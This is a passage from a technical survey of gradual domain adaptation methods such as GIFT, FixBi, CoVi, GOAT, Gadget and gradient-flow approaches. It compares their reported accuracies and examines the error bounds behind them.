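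Ordinary mixup is meant to smooth the transition between classes, so preferring matching labels would be a mistake there. Zhang and colleagues got no such gains when they mixed only examples of the same class. GIFT prefers matching labels because it needs a transition between domains that keeps the class the same.

The pairing relies on target pseudo-labels, the same labels that make direct adaptation fail. In the toy example, the original boundary at 2 puts both target classes in B, so A has no proper partner. But the teacher changes every round, so the pairing can correct itself. Suppose that $\lambda$ rises in steps of 0.1, that A's examples are paired at random until they have proper partners, and that there is no confidence filter. At $\lambda = 0.4$, A's mixes lie at 1.2 and 2.8 and B's at 3.6 and 5.2, so the boundary settles at 3.2. The target class at 3 is now on the correct side,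 and every later pair is right. If the target classes are at 5 and 9 instead, the pairing never corrects itself, and the final classifier labels everything B.

### When mixing helps

The earlier tests on distorted CIFAR10 pictures also included GIFT. The paper calls the repeated rounds described with those tests iterative self-training. At 1,000 training steps, GIFT had 20 rounds and iterative self-training had five. At 500 steps, GIFT still had 20 and iterative self-training had two. The results are percentages of target pictures classified correctly.

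| Target pictures | No adaptation | Iterative, 1,000 steps | GIFT, 1,000 steps | Iterative, 500 steps | GIFT, 500 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blurred, all to the same degree | 35.1 | 31.1 | 54.5 | 35.5 | 52.1 |
| Translated by 50–100% | 26.2 | 65.8 | 72.9 | 47.7 | 83.2 |
| Translated by 0–100% | 55.1 | 80.8 | 85.9 | 62.9 | 83.5 |
| Scaled by varying amounts | 55.9 | 57.8 | 61.5 | 57.3 | 67.7 |
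| Rotated by 55–60 degrees | 38.0 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 40.8 | 41.8 |

GIFT performs best in every comparison. Its extra rounds don't fully explain this, because iterative self-training got worse when Abnar and colleagues ran it for many more rounds. The order of the mixes also matters, since extra rounds helped much less when they presented mixes at every ratio together instead of raising $\lambda$.

At 1,000 steps, GIFT's advantage is 23 points on blurred pictures, where the target contains no mild examples. The advantage is only 5 points on pictures translated by 0–100%, where the target contains many. We would expect this if mixing replaces missing intermediate data.

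Rotation doesn't fit the pattern. All the rotated targets are within 5 degrees of one another, so they offer almost no gradation, yet GIFT adds only 4 points. The kind of shift probably matters too. Averaging a sharp picture with a blurred copy of itself gives a partly blurred picture, which is a real intermediate step, but doing the same with an upright picture and a rotated copy gives a double exposure rather than a picture rotated halfway. That doesn't explain why GIFT does well on translation, where averaging two translated copies also gives a double exposure. Convolutional networks apply the same filters at every position, so they may cope better with displaced objects than with rotated ones.

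The 500-step results also call for some caution. Abnar and colleagues describe GIFT as more stable than iterative self-training when training is short, but GIFT's accuracy rose by 10 points on the 50–100% translations and by 6 on scaled pictures when they halved the training. Either the longer runs trained for too long or the results vary a lot between runs, and the tables give no error margins. The large gain on blur appears at both lengths, so it is much more convincing than the small gain on rotation.

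The advantage nearly disappears on natural shifts. Both methods start from the best of several source classifiers, some of which had already used unlabelled target data.

| Data set | Shift | Best starting classifier | Iterative self-training | GIFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office-31 | Online shop photographs to webcam pictures | 75.0 | 77.1 | 76.1 |
| FMoW | Satellite images from different years | 52.5 | 53.9 | 53.9 |
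| Camelyon17 | Tissue slides from another hospital | 93.4 | 96.6 | 97.3 |
| ImageNet-R | Photographs to drawings and other renditions | 38.5 | 44.8 | 46.2 |

One likely reason is that natural targets already contain some examples close to the source, so iterative self-training can use them as intermediate steps. Another is that a weighted average of two real images may not resemble any stage of a natural shift. These results don't distinguish between the two explanations, although even on a two-moon toy dataset, GIFT gave only about half the gain of real intermediate steps.

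On Camelyon17, Abnar and colleagues tried ordinary mixup among the labelled source slides before adaptation, and accuracy on the new hospital fell from 80.7% to 59.1%. When they instead kept each image's content in place and moved only the mean and spread of its features towards those of another image, accuracy rose to 89.6%. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, so changing overall feature statistics probably imitates this shift better than blending two slides.

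### Mixing across classes

Two other methods mix source and target pictures without requiring the two to share a class. Like mixup, they mix the labels too, using pseudo-labels for the target pictures. Their mixes don't move steadily from source to target, so they form intermediate domains but not a sequence.

*FixBi* (Na, Jung and colleagues, 2020) trains two networks, one on mixes that are 70% source and 30% target, and the other on mixes with the proportions reversed. The mostly source mixes have more reliable labels, but the mostly target mixes are closer to the target domain. After a warm-up period, each network's confident predictions on target pictures become pseudo-labels for the other. Each network also learns to reduce the probability of its own unconfident predictions, and both learn to agree on half-and-half mixes.

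On Office-31, the starting method averaged 82.2% over six source–target pairs. Adding fixed-ratio mixing raised the average to 85.5%, then mutual teaching raised it to 87.0%, and the remaining parts to 89.3%. The two networks need different ratios. With only mixing and mutual teaching, two source-heavy networks reached 84.7% and two target-heavy ones 84.2%, compared with 87.0% for one of each.

FixBi's most useful result for anyone building intermediate data is that a random mixing ratio can sharply reduce accuracy. In the shift from shop photographs to webcam pictures, the target-heavy network normally used a fixed 30% source share. Without mutual teaching, replacing this with a random share between 0 and 50% cut the network's accuracy from 86.0% to 29.6%. A mix with almost no source has almost no human label, so the network learns mainly from pseudo-labels that may be wrong. GIFT also ends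 with pure target features, but by then its teacher has adapted through all the earlier mixes.

The later method, CoVi, starts from a finding by Na, Han and colleagues (2021) in *Contrastive Vicinal Space for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. Before adaptation, a classifier often gives a mix the source picture's label even when more than half of the mix is target. They call this equilibrium collapse. In a network trained with true labels for both domains, the label switches at around 50%.

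CoVi trains a small extra network to find the mixing ratio at which the classifier is most uncertain about each pair of source and target pictures, then trains the classifier on mixes at that ratio. It also trains the classifier so that its two most likely labels swap order between mixes just below that ratio and mixes just above it. Finally, it mixes each target picture separately with small amounts of two different source pictures and trains the classifier to give both mixes the same label.

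| Method | Office-31 | Office-Home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting method | 86.5 | 65.7 |
| FixBi | 91.4 | 72.7 |
| CoVi | 91.8 | 73.1 |

These figures come from Na and colleagues, who start from a stronger method than the one in the FixBi breakdown above. Training at the most uncertain ratio accounts for most of CoVi's gain on Office-31, raising accuracy from 86.5% to 90.4%. But learning a ratio for every pair scores only 0.4 points higher than using two fixed ratios. The Office-Home results are more relevant to whether mixing can create intermediate examples, because that data set has no natural intermediate images, and a method that included mixing still improved accuracy by 7 points.

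Equilibrium collapse may also affect GIFT. If the teacher mislabels a target truck as a car, GIFT mixes it with a source car. The source part then shifts the prediction towards "car", possibly even when the mix is mostly truck, and the mistake survives into later rounds. Na and colleagues measured the effect on mixed images, so it is unclear whether it is as strong in GIFT, which mixes features.

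### Mixing losses instead of examples

Two methods from 2025 leave the examples alone and mix the training penalties of neighbouring domains. Wang and Huang (2025), in *GDO*, call their version Gradual Domain Osmosis. In the notation used earlier, with $\hat{y}$ for the current model's labels, the next model minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\, \frac{1}{|S_i|} \sum_{x \in S_i} \ell\big(M_{\theta'}(x), \hat{y}(x)\big) + \lambda\, \frac{1}{|S_{i+1}|} \sum_{x \in S_{i+1}} \ell\big(M_{\theta'}(x), \hat{y}(x)\big)$$

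As $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, training shifts from one domain to the next. Wang and Huang add a term that favours a wide margin on upcoming data and another that keeps each model close to the previous one. *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation*, which they co-wrote, uses the same weighted loss. It pairs batches from the two domains and relabels each batch with the latest model, so later batches benefit from earlier corrections.

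Both methods assume an ordered sequence of given domains and try to make the shift between neighbouring domains more gradual. They can run with only a source and a target, but are unlikely to help much in that case. A loss with weights of 0.95 and 0.05 is, on average, the same as an ordinary loss on data drawn 95% from one domain and 5% from the other. Without real intermediate domains, either method therefore trains on the same kind of blends that Kumar and colleagues tested in 2020, which barely improved on direct adaptation.

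The two 2025 papers contain the same grid of results, so they count as one set of experiments. Each cell below gives accuracy first without intermediate weights, then with four between each pair of neighbouring domains.

| Real intermediate domains | Rotated MNIST | Color-Shift MNIST | Portraits | Cover Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.5 → 83.6 | 86.2 → 86.6 | 83.7 → 85.1 | 69.7 → 71.8 |
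| One | 95.9 → 96.8 | 98.1 → 98.3 | 84.1 → 84.7 | 70.1 → 74.4 |
| Four | 96.9 → 96.9 | 98.3 → 98.2 | 85.3 → 85.4 | 73.1 → 73.4 |

On Rotated MNIST, one real intermediate domain adds 14 points, while four intermediate weights add 2. Color-Shift MNIST shows the same contrast. On Portraits and Cover Type, the weights help at least as much as one real domain, though neither helps much. Combining the two works best on Cover Type, where weighting adds 4.3 points when one real domain is already available.

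A separate experiment tested whether the weight has to rise steadily. With only a source and a target from Rotated MNIST and four intermediate steps, *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* reports 88.1% accuracy when the weight rises in equal steps, 86.1% when it is random and 84.1% when it stays at one half. A steady rise looks best, but the size of the benefit is doubtful because the main grid gives 83.6% for what appears to be the same setting as the 88.1% result.

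The highest accuracy on Rotated MNIST in either paper, 97.6%, comes from a run with four real intermediate domains. The first limitation the researchers list for dynamic weighting is that it relies heavily on the availability and quality of such domains.

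## What does optimal transport add to simple mixing?

Mixing requires a suitable target partner for each source example. GIFT pairs examples within small batches, using pseudo-labels that may be wrong. Optimal transport pairs the two whole data sets at once, using only the distances between their examples. There is also a theoretical argument that mixing these pairs gives the best sequence of intermediate domains.

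### From a pairing to a path

With $m$ source examples and $n$ target examples, a transport plan is an $m \times n$ table $\gamma$. The entry $\gamma_{ij}$ is the share of the total mass that moves from source example $i$ to target example $j$. Each row adds up to $1/m$ and each column to $1/n$, so every example counts equally within its data set. The optimal transport plan is the table with the lowest total cost, where the cost of a move depends on its distance.

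Suppose the source points are at 0 and 4 and the target points at 1, 5 and 7. Each source point holds half of the mass, and each target point must receive a third. The optimal plan moves 1/3 from 0 to 1, 1/6 from 0 to 5, 1/6 from 4 to 5, and 1/3 from 4 to 7.

If all the mass travels in straight lines at constant speed, the distributions along the way form the Wasserstein geodesic, the shortest path from source to target. Halfway along, the example's distribution has points at 0.5, 2.5, 4.5 and 5.5, with weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3.

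The optimal transport plan does not use labels, so wrong pseudo-labels cannot affect it. In the toy case where GIFT never recovers, classes A and B are at 0 and 4 in the source and at 5 and 9 in the target. Pairing 0 with 5 and 4 with 9 gives an average squared distance of 25, while pairing 0 with 9 and 4 with 5 gives 41. A plan that minimizes squared distance therefore keeps each class together. If both classes then move in four steps of 1.25, ordinary self-training labels both correctly at the end. Under large shifts, though, an optimal plan can pair examples of different classes.

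### The path-length argument

The case for the geodesic rests on an error bound that Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved and that He and colleagues later used to design a method:

$$\varepsilon_T \leq \varepsilon_0 + O\left(T\Delta + \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}}\right) + \tilde{O}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}\right)$$

Here $\varepsilon_T$ is the final classifier's error on the target, $\varepsilon_0$ is the first classifier's error on the source, and $T$ is the number of steps. $\Delta$ is the average Wasserstein distance between neighbouring domains, and $n$ is the number of unlabelled examples in each domain. The symbols $O$ and $\tilde{O}$ hide constants and slowly growing factors.

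The product $T\Delta$ is the total length of the path. By the triangle inequality, it is at least the distance from source to target, and it equals that distance when the domains lie on the geodesic. The earlier source, at 0 and 4, and target, at 1 and 7, are 2 apart. Pairing 0 with 1 and 4 with 7 puts the halfway domain at 0.5 and 5.5, which is 1 unit from each end, so the path has length 2. Pairing 0 with 7 and 4 with 1 puts the halfway domain at 3.5 and 2.5, which is 1.5 units from the source and 2.5 from the target, so the path has length 4.

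However, path length alone does not justify taking small steps, because a single jump from source to target is also a shortest path. The term $T/\sqrt{n}$, which covers the errors that each round of pseudo-labelling adds, grows with the number of steps $T$. Only the last term shrinks, and it shrinks too little to offset that growth. If the hidden constants all equal 1, the value of $T$ that minimises the bound is always below 1.

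He et al. therefore limit the average step and take as many steps as the distance requires. A distance of 10 with a limit of 0.5 takes 20 steps. The limit must be set by a separate criterion, such as the condition of Kumar et al. that no example should move as far as the margin. Huang et al. object that any path of separate steps may accumulate errors and make too little use of the smoothness of a gradual shift.

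The choice of $p$ in the Wasserstein distance matters, although the bound holds for every $p$. If the whole source is at 0 and the whole target is at 10, moving all the mass by 0.5 in each of 20 steps gives a path of length 10 for every $p$. The blends that Kumar and colleagues tested in 2020 would instead move 5% of the mass by the full 10 units at each step. With $p = 1$, each of those steps also has length 0.5, so the blends have the same path length and the same bound, even though they barely improved on direct adaptation. With $p = 2$, each step has length $\sqrt{0.05 \times 100}$, or about 2.24, and the path is about 45 units long. The path-length argument therefore supports moving examples over blending data sets only when $p$ is greater than 1.

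The bound also uses distances between labelled data, but the target and generated domains have no labels. He and colleagues therefore assume that there is a feature space in which labels depend on features in the same way in every domain. For example, a portrait with given features would be as likely to show a girl in 1930 as in 1970. Under this assumption, distances between unlabelled features can replace distances between labelled data.

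The assumption is strong. In the toy case with target classes at 5 and 9, position 4 belongs to class B at the start, but class A passes through it on the way to 5. Raw position therefore violates the assumption, although the pairing is still correct.

### How GOAT works

The method that He and colleagues built on this argument is GOAT, short for Generative Gradual Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport. It runs as follows:

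1. Encode every source and target example as features.
2. Find the optimal transport plan between the two sets of features.
3. For each step $t$ from 1 to $T$ and each non-zero entry $\gamma_{ij}$ of the plan, place a point with weight $\gamma_{ij}$ at

$$z = \frac{T-t}{T}\, z_{\text{source},i} + \frac{t}{T}\, z_{\text{target},j}$$

4. Self-train the classifier on each generated domain in order, with the option of using the weights in the loss.

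As in GIFT, the last round is ordinary self-training on the target. If some real intermediate domains exist, GOAT treats each pair of neighbours as a source and a target and generates domains between them. With three real intermediate domains and three generated ones between each pair of neighbours, the full sequence has 17 domains, including the source and target.

GOAT uses GIFT's formula with $\lambda = t/T$, but GIFT computes new pairings for each batch, while GOAT solves for one transport plan and uses it for the whole path.

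The encoder is the first part of a neural network, and the classifier is the rest. In GOAT, He et al. first train the encoder by self-training through the available real domains, then freeze it. The real intermediate data therefore affect both the features and the gaps that GOAT has to fill.

### Computing the plan

Finding the optimal plan is a linear program, which means minimising a sum of costs subject to linear constraints:

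$$\min_{\gamma \geq 0} \sum_{i,j} \gamma_{ij}\, c(z_{\text{source},i}, z_{\text{target},j}) \quad \text{with row sums } \frac{1}{m} \text{ and column sums } \frac{1}{n}$$

For Rotated MNIST, with 50,000 images at each end, the table has 2.5 billion entries. But the linear program has an optimal solution with at most $m + n - 1$ non-zero entries, which is 99,999 for these images, so storing the finished plan takes little memory. The plan in the earlier example, with two source points and three target points, had four non-zero entries.

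Time is a bigger problem, because the exact solution for two sets of $n$ examples takes time proportional to $n^3 \log n$, so doubling the data multiplies the time by more than eight. For large data sets, He and colleagues suggest adding an entropy term, $\lambda \sum_{i,j} \gamma_{ij} \log \gamma_{ij}$, to the cost, where the fixed setting $\lambda$ controls how strongly the term spreads mass over many pairs. The time then grows roughly as $n^2$, so doubling the data multiplies it by about four.

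The approximate plan, however, gives almost every pair a little mass, so each generated domain could contain billions of points. Two cutoffs proposed by He and colleagues reduce the number. One removes entries close to zero. The other uses the source labels, which the pairing otherwise ignores. It carries them across the plan to the target and removes target examples that receive an unclear mixture of labels. For instance, it would keep a digit that gets 90% of its mass from 3s and remove one that gets half from 3s and half from 8s.

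The researchers say the cutoffs make no noticeable difference to accuracy when the thresholds are well chosen. But their published experiments use an exact solver, so those results do not test the approximation.

### Why rotation needs an encoder

GOAT moves examples along straight lines, but real shifts can follow curves. For example, rotating the point (1, 0) by 60 degrees around the origin moves it along a circle of radius 1 to (0.5, 0.866). Halfway through the rotation, the point is at (0.866, 0.5), still at a distance of 1 from the origin. The midpoint of the straight line between the start and end positions is (0.75, 0.433), which is inside the circle, only 0.866 from the origin.

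Much the same happens with pictures. Rotating a digit moves its ink without adding or removing any, so the sum of the squared pixel values stays roughly constant. The rotated copies therefore lie close to a sphere in the space of pixel values. Their average lies inside the sphere, which is why mixing rotated pictures produces a double exposure.

A suitable encoder straightens the curve. If it represents each point on the circle by radius and angle, the path runs from (1, 0°) to (1, 60°), and the midpoint is (1, 30°), as it should be. A network does not receive these coordinates, but it may learn features that behave similarly. For example, He and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, which compresses each picture into a short code and reconstructs the picture from it. After they train it on source and target digits, codes between the two ends decode into digits at intermediate angles.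 Interpolating the pixels directly does not reproduce the rotation well.

Color-Shift MNIST does not need an encoder for interpolation. The shift adds 1 to every pixel, so the true halfway image has 0.5 added to each, which is what a straight line in input space gives.

Real intermediate domains also reduce the error on curved paths. With a real domain at 30 degrees, GOAT draws two lines that each cover 30 degrees, so their midpoints lie 0.966 from the centre instead of 0.866. On Rotated MNIST, generated domains did not help when there were no real ones, and He and colleagues suggest that this curvature may be why.

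### Testing the encoder and the pairing

He and colleagues tested the choice of features on Rotated MNIST, with two real intermediate domains and four generated ones in each gap. They generated the domains either in input space or after one of the network's four convolutional layers. Generating them after the second layer worked best, with 70.3% accuracy, compared with 61.6% without generated domains. Accuracy was much lower in input space and also fell in the deeper layers.

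That fall is surprising, because one might expect deeper features to straighten the path more. One possible reason is that GOAT freezes the encoder, so a deeper encoder leaves fewer layers free to adapt. The best layer may well differ for another network or kind of shift.

A second experiment on the same data compared four transport plans:

- The random plan pairs examples at random and gives each pair a random weight.
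- The uniform plan also pairs examples at random but gives every pair the same weight.
- The optimal plan is the one that GOAT normally uses.
- The oracle plan pairs each digit with its own rotated copy, which is possible because the source and target contain the same images.

Random and uniform plans gave little or no improvement over gradual self-training without generated domains. The optimal plan did much better and came close to the oracle, so mixing alone does not explain GOAT's gain on this data set. The failure of random pairing agrees with what Abnar and colleagues found for GIFT.

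The experiment does not test pairing each source digit with a random target digit of the same class. In GIFT, choosing partners at random within a pseudo-labelled class worked about as well as matching by distance, so it is unclear whether GOAT benefits from the shortest path itself or only from pairing digits of the same class. Even if only the class match matters, optimal transport has a practical advantage because it can find partners of the same class without relying on target pseudo-labels.

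He and colleagues also used the same network to compare GOAT with CoVi, the mixing method that searches for the ratio at which the prediction is most uncertain. With two real intermediate domains, the accuracies were as follows.

| Method | Rotated MNIST | Color-Shift MNIST | Portraits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradual self-training | 61.6 | 67.6 | 77.0 |
| CoVi | 64.2 | 77.6 | 79.8 |
| GOAT | 70.3 | 90.3 | 79.9 |

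GOAT clearly leads on the two artificial shifts but not on the photographs. Its figures are the best of four settings for the number of generated domains, which slightly favors it in the comparison. On this evidence, optimal transport adds a good deal to mixing when the shift is regular, but perhaps nothing when it is as irregular as the change in school portraits.

### Extending the path to graphs

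A graph is a network of nodes joined by links. In a citation data set, for example, the nodes may be authors, with links between those who have written a paper together and research fields as the classes. A graph neural network classifies each node from its own features and those of its neighbours. Interpolating only the features would not determine which of the new nodes should be linked.

Zeng, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Pave Your Own Path*, solve this with the Fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares features and links together:

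$$d^2 = \min_{S} \left[ (1-\alpha) \sum_{u,v} M(u,v)^2\, S(u,v) + \alpha \sum_{u,u',v,v'} \big(A_0(u,u') - A_1(v,v')\big)^2\, S(u,v)\, S(u',v') \right]$$

The plan $S$ pairs source nodes $u$ with target nodes $v$, and $M$ is the distance between their features. The entry $A_0(u,u')$ is 1 if source nodes $u$ and $u'$ are linked and 0 otherwise, and $A_1$ is defined the same way for target nodes. The second sum therefore grows when the plan pairs two linked nodes with two unlinked ones. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how much the links count.

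Their method, Gadget, aligns the two graphs and then interpolates both the features and the links. With three steps, a link that exists only in the source has strength 2/3 after the first step, 1/3 after the second and 0 at the end. An exact path can need a node for every pair of source and target nodes, or about 44 million for their two citation networks. Gadget uses an approximation with far fewer nodes. On graphs of 10,000 nodes, shrinking the approximation to a quarter of its size cut the running time from 175 to 30 seconds.

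Zeng and colleagues also prove an error bound. For equal steps along the shortest path between graphs at distance $d$, it becomes

$$\text{target error} \leq \text{source error} + C_f\, \delta\, T + \frac{C d^2}{T}$$

where $\delta$ limits the training error of each step and $C_f$ and $C$ are constants. Unlike the bound for GOAT, this one gives a direct reason to take more than one step. If both constants and $d$ equal 1 and $\delta$ is 0.04, the added error is 1.04 with one step, 0.40 with five and 0.85 with twenty.

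But the benefit depends on the squared distance, which rests on a doubtful assumption. The proof requires that when a model's output changes, its loss changes by at most a constant times the square of that change. Squared error violates this, although Zeng and colleagues call the assumption mild and say that common losses satisfy it. If the correct value is 1 and the output rises from 0.5 to 0.501, the squared error changes by about 0.001, which is a thousand times the squared change in the output. For smaller changes the ratio grows without limit, so no constant is large enough. Under the more usual assumption that the loss changes by at most a constant times the change in output, $d^2/T$ would become $d$, and extra steps would only add error.

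The experiments are better evidence for taking several steps than the bound is. On synthetic graphs with 500 nodes, accuracy rose as the number of steps increased to three, then fell with more steps. The next table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed when Zeng and colleagues added Gadget to various direct adaptation methods.

| Graphs | Average change | Best case | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
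| Airports in different regions | +6.8 | +26.3 | −1.8 |
| Blog networks | +3.6 | +15.0 | −2.5 |
| Citation networks | +3.4 | +9.8 | −1.8 |
| Synthetic graphs | +36.5 | +48.0 | +16.7 |

Gadget did better in more than 90% of the comparisons on real graphs, but its average gains were far smaller than on synthetic graphs. When there was no shift, gradual adaptation did worse than direct adaptation, because it added pseudo-label errors and there was no shift to divide into smaller steps. On the airport graphs, accuracy fell when the distance measured only features or only links, so both seem to matter.

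*Gradual Domain Adaptation for Graph Learning* uses the same distance differently. Its method cuts both graphs into small parts and matches source parts with target parts. For each match, it generates new parts that minimise a weighted sum of the distances to the two originals. It then selects individual nodes for each domain, so one domain can include nodes from several generated graphs.

In tests on ten transfers, matching the parts at random gave an average accuracy 1.9 points lower than the full method. Using each generated graph as a whole domain, without selecting nodes, lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, and self-training without any generated graphs lowered it by 8.9. The generated graphs alone gave a little under half of the gain over self-training, and selecting nodes gave the rest. In one transfer between citation networks, using whole generated graphs was slightly worse than using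 none. The experiments also set aside a fifth of the target labels for validation, which would be impossible if the target had no labels.

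## Can a learned flow carry examples from source to target?

GOAT moves each source example along a straight line to a partner picked in advance. A flow needs no partners. It assigns a velocity to every position, and an example moves at whatever velocity it meets, so its path can bend. If $x(t)$ is the example's position at time $t$ and $v$ is the velocity, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = v(x, t), \qquad x(0) = \text{a source example}$$

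Suppose the flow brings the source to the target at $t = 1$. Stopping every example at $t = 0.25$, $0.5$ and $0.75$ gives three intermediate domains, and adding more stopping times gives more domains. A computer follows the flow in short steps of length $h$, adding $h\,v(x, t)$ to each example's position $x$ at every step.

A flow can easily represent rotation, which straight-line paths handle badly. If the velocity at position $(x, y)$ is $\frac{\pi}{3}(-y, x)$, every point rotates 60 degrees around the origin between $t = 0$ and $t = 1$, and its distance from the origin stays constant.

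When the velocity varies smoothly, different examples never meet, because two examples at the same position at the same time would have the same past and future. A flow can therefore also run backwards, from target to source. Learning the velocity from data is the hard part.

### Running the flow backwards

Sagawa and Hino designed their method for cases with few, distant intermediate domains. It needs labelled source data, unlabelled target data and, in practice, one or two real domains in between. It uses a normalizing flow, an invertible transformation that turns complicated data into a simple distribution while tracking each example's probability density.

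Time in this flow is the domain index. The source is at $t = 1$, the target is at $t = K$, and the intermediate domains are at the whole numbers between them. At $t = 0$ there is an artificial distribution with one round cluster for each class. Training sends each labelled source example to the cluster for its class. To classify a target example, the method uses the flow to carry it back through the intermediate domains and the source to $t = 0$, then assigns it the class of the nearest cluster centre. The method uses no self-training.

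For unlabelled data, training maximises likelihood. An example that moves back by one domain should land where that domain has many examples. Sagawa and Hino estimate the density at the landing point from the distance $\delta_k$ to the $k$-th nearest example of that domain:

$$\log p \approx -d \log \delta_k + \text{constant}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, halving the distance multiplies the estimated density by four. On its own, this term would reward sending every example to one crowded spot. A second term counteracts this by lowering the likelihood whenever the flow squeezes examples together.

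Neither term depends on the class of a target example, so a flow that carries target class A onto source class B can score as well as the correct flow. Real intermediate domains make this less likely because each class then moves only a short distance at a time. On a toy data set with five classes, the method classified 99.9% of target examples correctly with two intermediate domains and 18.1% without them, where guessing would give about 20%.

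The exact position of the intermediate data matters less. With digits rotated by 60 degrees as the target, a single intermediate domain worked best at 30 degrees. Accuracy was lower and more variable with that domain near 9 or 51 degrees, but still higher than with no intermediate domain.

Sagawa and Hino also tested two of their design choices on a two-moon data set. When they replaced the differential equation with a stack of separate invertible blocks, the examples jumped instead of moving continuously and did not reach the source. Replacing the nearest-neighbour estimate with a fitted mixture of 30 Gaussians also failed. The successful flow can generate intermediate data if it is stopped at a fractional time. On the two moons, these data look more plausible than those from optimal transport, though the comparison is based on pictures rather than accuracies.

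The method takes a lot of computation for long sequences of domains. With $K$ domains, counting the source and target, it has to solve the differential equation $K(K+1)/2$ times, or 6 times for three domains and 55 for ten. Normalizing flows also work poorly on data that occupy only a thin part of their space, as images do, so the researchers first compress the data with UMAP, using the source labels as well. They recommend ordinary gradual self-training when there are many closely spaced domains.

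### Following a gradient towards the target

*Gradual Domain Adaptation via Gradient Flow* (Zhuang, Zhang and Wei, 2024) presents GGF, a method that needs no real intermediate domains, only labelled source data and unlabelled target data. GGF moves the source examples toward the target, and three terms determine how they move.

The main term reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the moving distribution $\mu_t$ differs from the target distribution $\pi$:

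$$\text{KL}(\mu_t \,|\, \pi) = \int \mu_t(x) \log \frac{\mu_t(x)}{\pi(x)}\, dx$$

The velocity that reduces it fastest is $\nabla \log \pi(x) - \nabla \log \mu_t(x)$. The first part moves examples towards places where target examples are dense. The second spreads them out, so that they do not all pile up at the densest point. Random noise spreads them out equally well, so GGF uses the Langevin algorithm, which repeats the update

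$$x \leftarrow x + \eta_1 \nabla \log \pi(x) + \sqrt{2\eta_1}\, \xi$$

where $\eta_1$ is a step size and $\xi$ is random noise from a standard normal distribution. For example, let the target be a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 1. The gradient at $x$ is then $10 - x$, which is 6 for an example at 4. With $\eta_1 = 0.03$, GGF's setting for Portraits, the example drifts by 0.18 and also gets a random kick of about 0.24. One update is mostly noise, but over many updates the drift adds up while the kicks tend to cancel.

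The gradient $\nabla \log \pi$ is the score of the target distribution, and GGF has to estimate it from samples. It uses denoising score matching, which adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to a target example $x$ to get $\tilde{x}$, then trains a network to output $(x - \tilde{x})/\sigma^2$ from $\tilde{x}$ alone. If $x = 10$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\tilde{x} = 10.5$, the correct output is −2, which points back towards the real example. Averaged over the target examples that could have produced $\tilde{x}$, the correct output is the score of the slightly blurred target distribution. But the network trains only near target examples, so its estimates are least reliable where the source examples start.

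The classifier term protects the labels. It moves each example in the direction that reduces

$$L = (1 - \lambda)\, L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{H}}$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the current classifier's error on the example's known label, $L_{\text{H}}$ is the uncertainty of its prediction, and $\lambda$ balances the two. A portrait of a girl therefore tends to stay on the side of the boundary that the classifier labels "girl", and to move away from the boundary.

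The last term, a rectified flow, limits the noise. It draws a random source example $x_0$ and a random target example $x_1$, picks a point on the straight line between them, and trains a network to predict the displacement $x_1 - x_0$ from that point. Many lines pass close to any given point, so the network learns their average displacement.

Together, the three terms give

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta_1 s(x_t) + \sqrt{2\eta_1}\,\xi - \eta_2 \nabla_x L(x_t, h_t, y) + \eta_3 v(x_t)$$

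where $s$ is the estimated score, $h_t$ is the current classifier, $y$ is the example's label and $v$ is the rectified flow. After a fixed number of updates, the new positions form the next intermediate domain, and the classifier retrains on them.

Every generated example starts as a source example and keeps its human label, so the classifier can train on the original labels at every step and pseudo-label errors cannot accumulate. The labels stay correct only if each example remains within its own class as it moves. In the toy case where class A moves from 0 to 5 and class B from 4 to 9, the first boundary is at 2, and the classifier term would stop A from crossing it if it stayed there. But the classifier retrains on the moved, labelled examples after each short move, so the boundary moves with them.

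GGF also needs a stopping rule. The Wasserstein distance between the moving examples and the target falls steadily with the score term alone, but once the classifier term is added, it falls to a minimum and then rises. GGF therefore measures the distance at intervals and stops when it no longer falls, which requires no target labels.

### Which parts of GGF matter

On Portraits, accuracy is 82.7% with the score term alone and 86.2% with all three terms. Adding only one of the other two terms gives an accuracy in between. For digits rotated by up to 60 degrees, adding both other terms raises accuracy from 47.0% to 54.2%, and Zhuang and colleagues stress the classifier term's role in this gain. For digits rotated by up to 45 degrees, the score term alone gives 66.2%, and the other two add only 1.5 points.

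The next table shows accuracy on Portraits when one step size changes and the other two stay fixed.

| Step size, relative to the default | 25% | 50% | 100% | 200% | 400% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score term | 79.0 | 79.2 | 86.4 | 84.8 | 84.1 |
| Classifier term | 84.8 | 85.8 | 86.4 | 78.9 | 68.0 |
| Rectified flow | 85.9 | 86.1 | 86.4 | 86.2 | 85.8 |

Accuracy drops sharply when the score term is too weak or the classifier term too strong. In both cases, examples move away from the decision boundary instead of towards the target. For Portraits and the digits, Zhuang and colleagues chose the step sizes automatically, by minimising the final distance to the target. This failed on larger data sets because gradients vanished over the many updates, so they searched a grid of settings instead.

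They also compared keeping the source labels with relabelling the moved examples by self-training. On Portraits, self-training did better when the intermediate domains were very close together, but keeping the labels did better, and more consistently, when the domains were farther apart. On digits rotated by up to 60 degrees, self-training did poorly with closely spaced domains because it went through so many rounds of pseudo-labelling. In both tests, retraining the classifier along the way beat retraining it only once at the end, so the intermediate domains are useful even when every example already has a label.

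The theory behind GGF is weaker than these experiments. Zhuang and colleagues prove a bound on the target error, and the part that depends on the flow is proportional to

$$\eta N U + 2(1 - \eta m)^N\, W_2(\mu_0, \pi) + C\sqrt{\eta}$$

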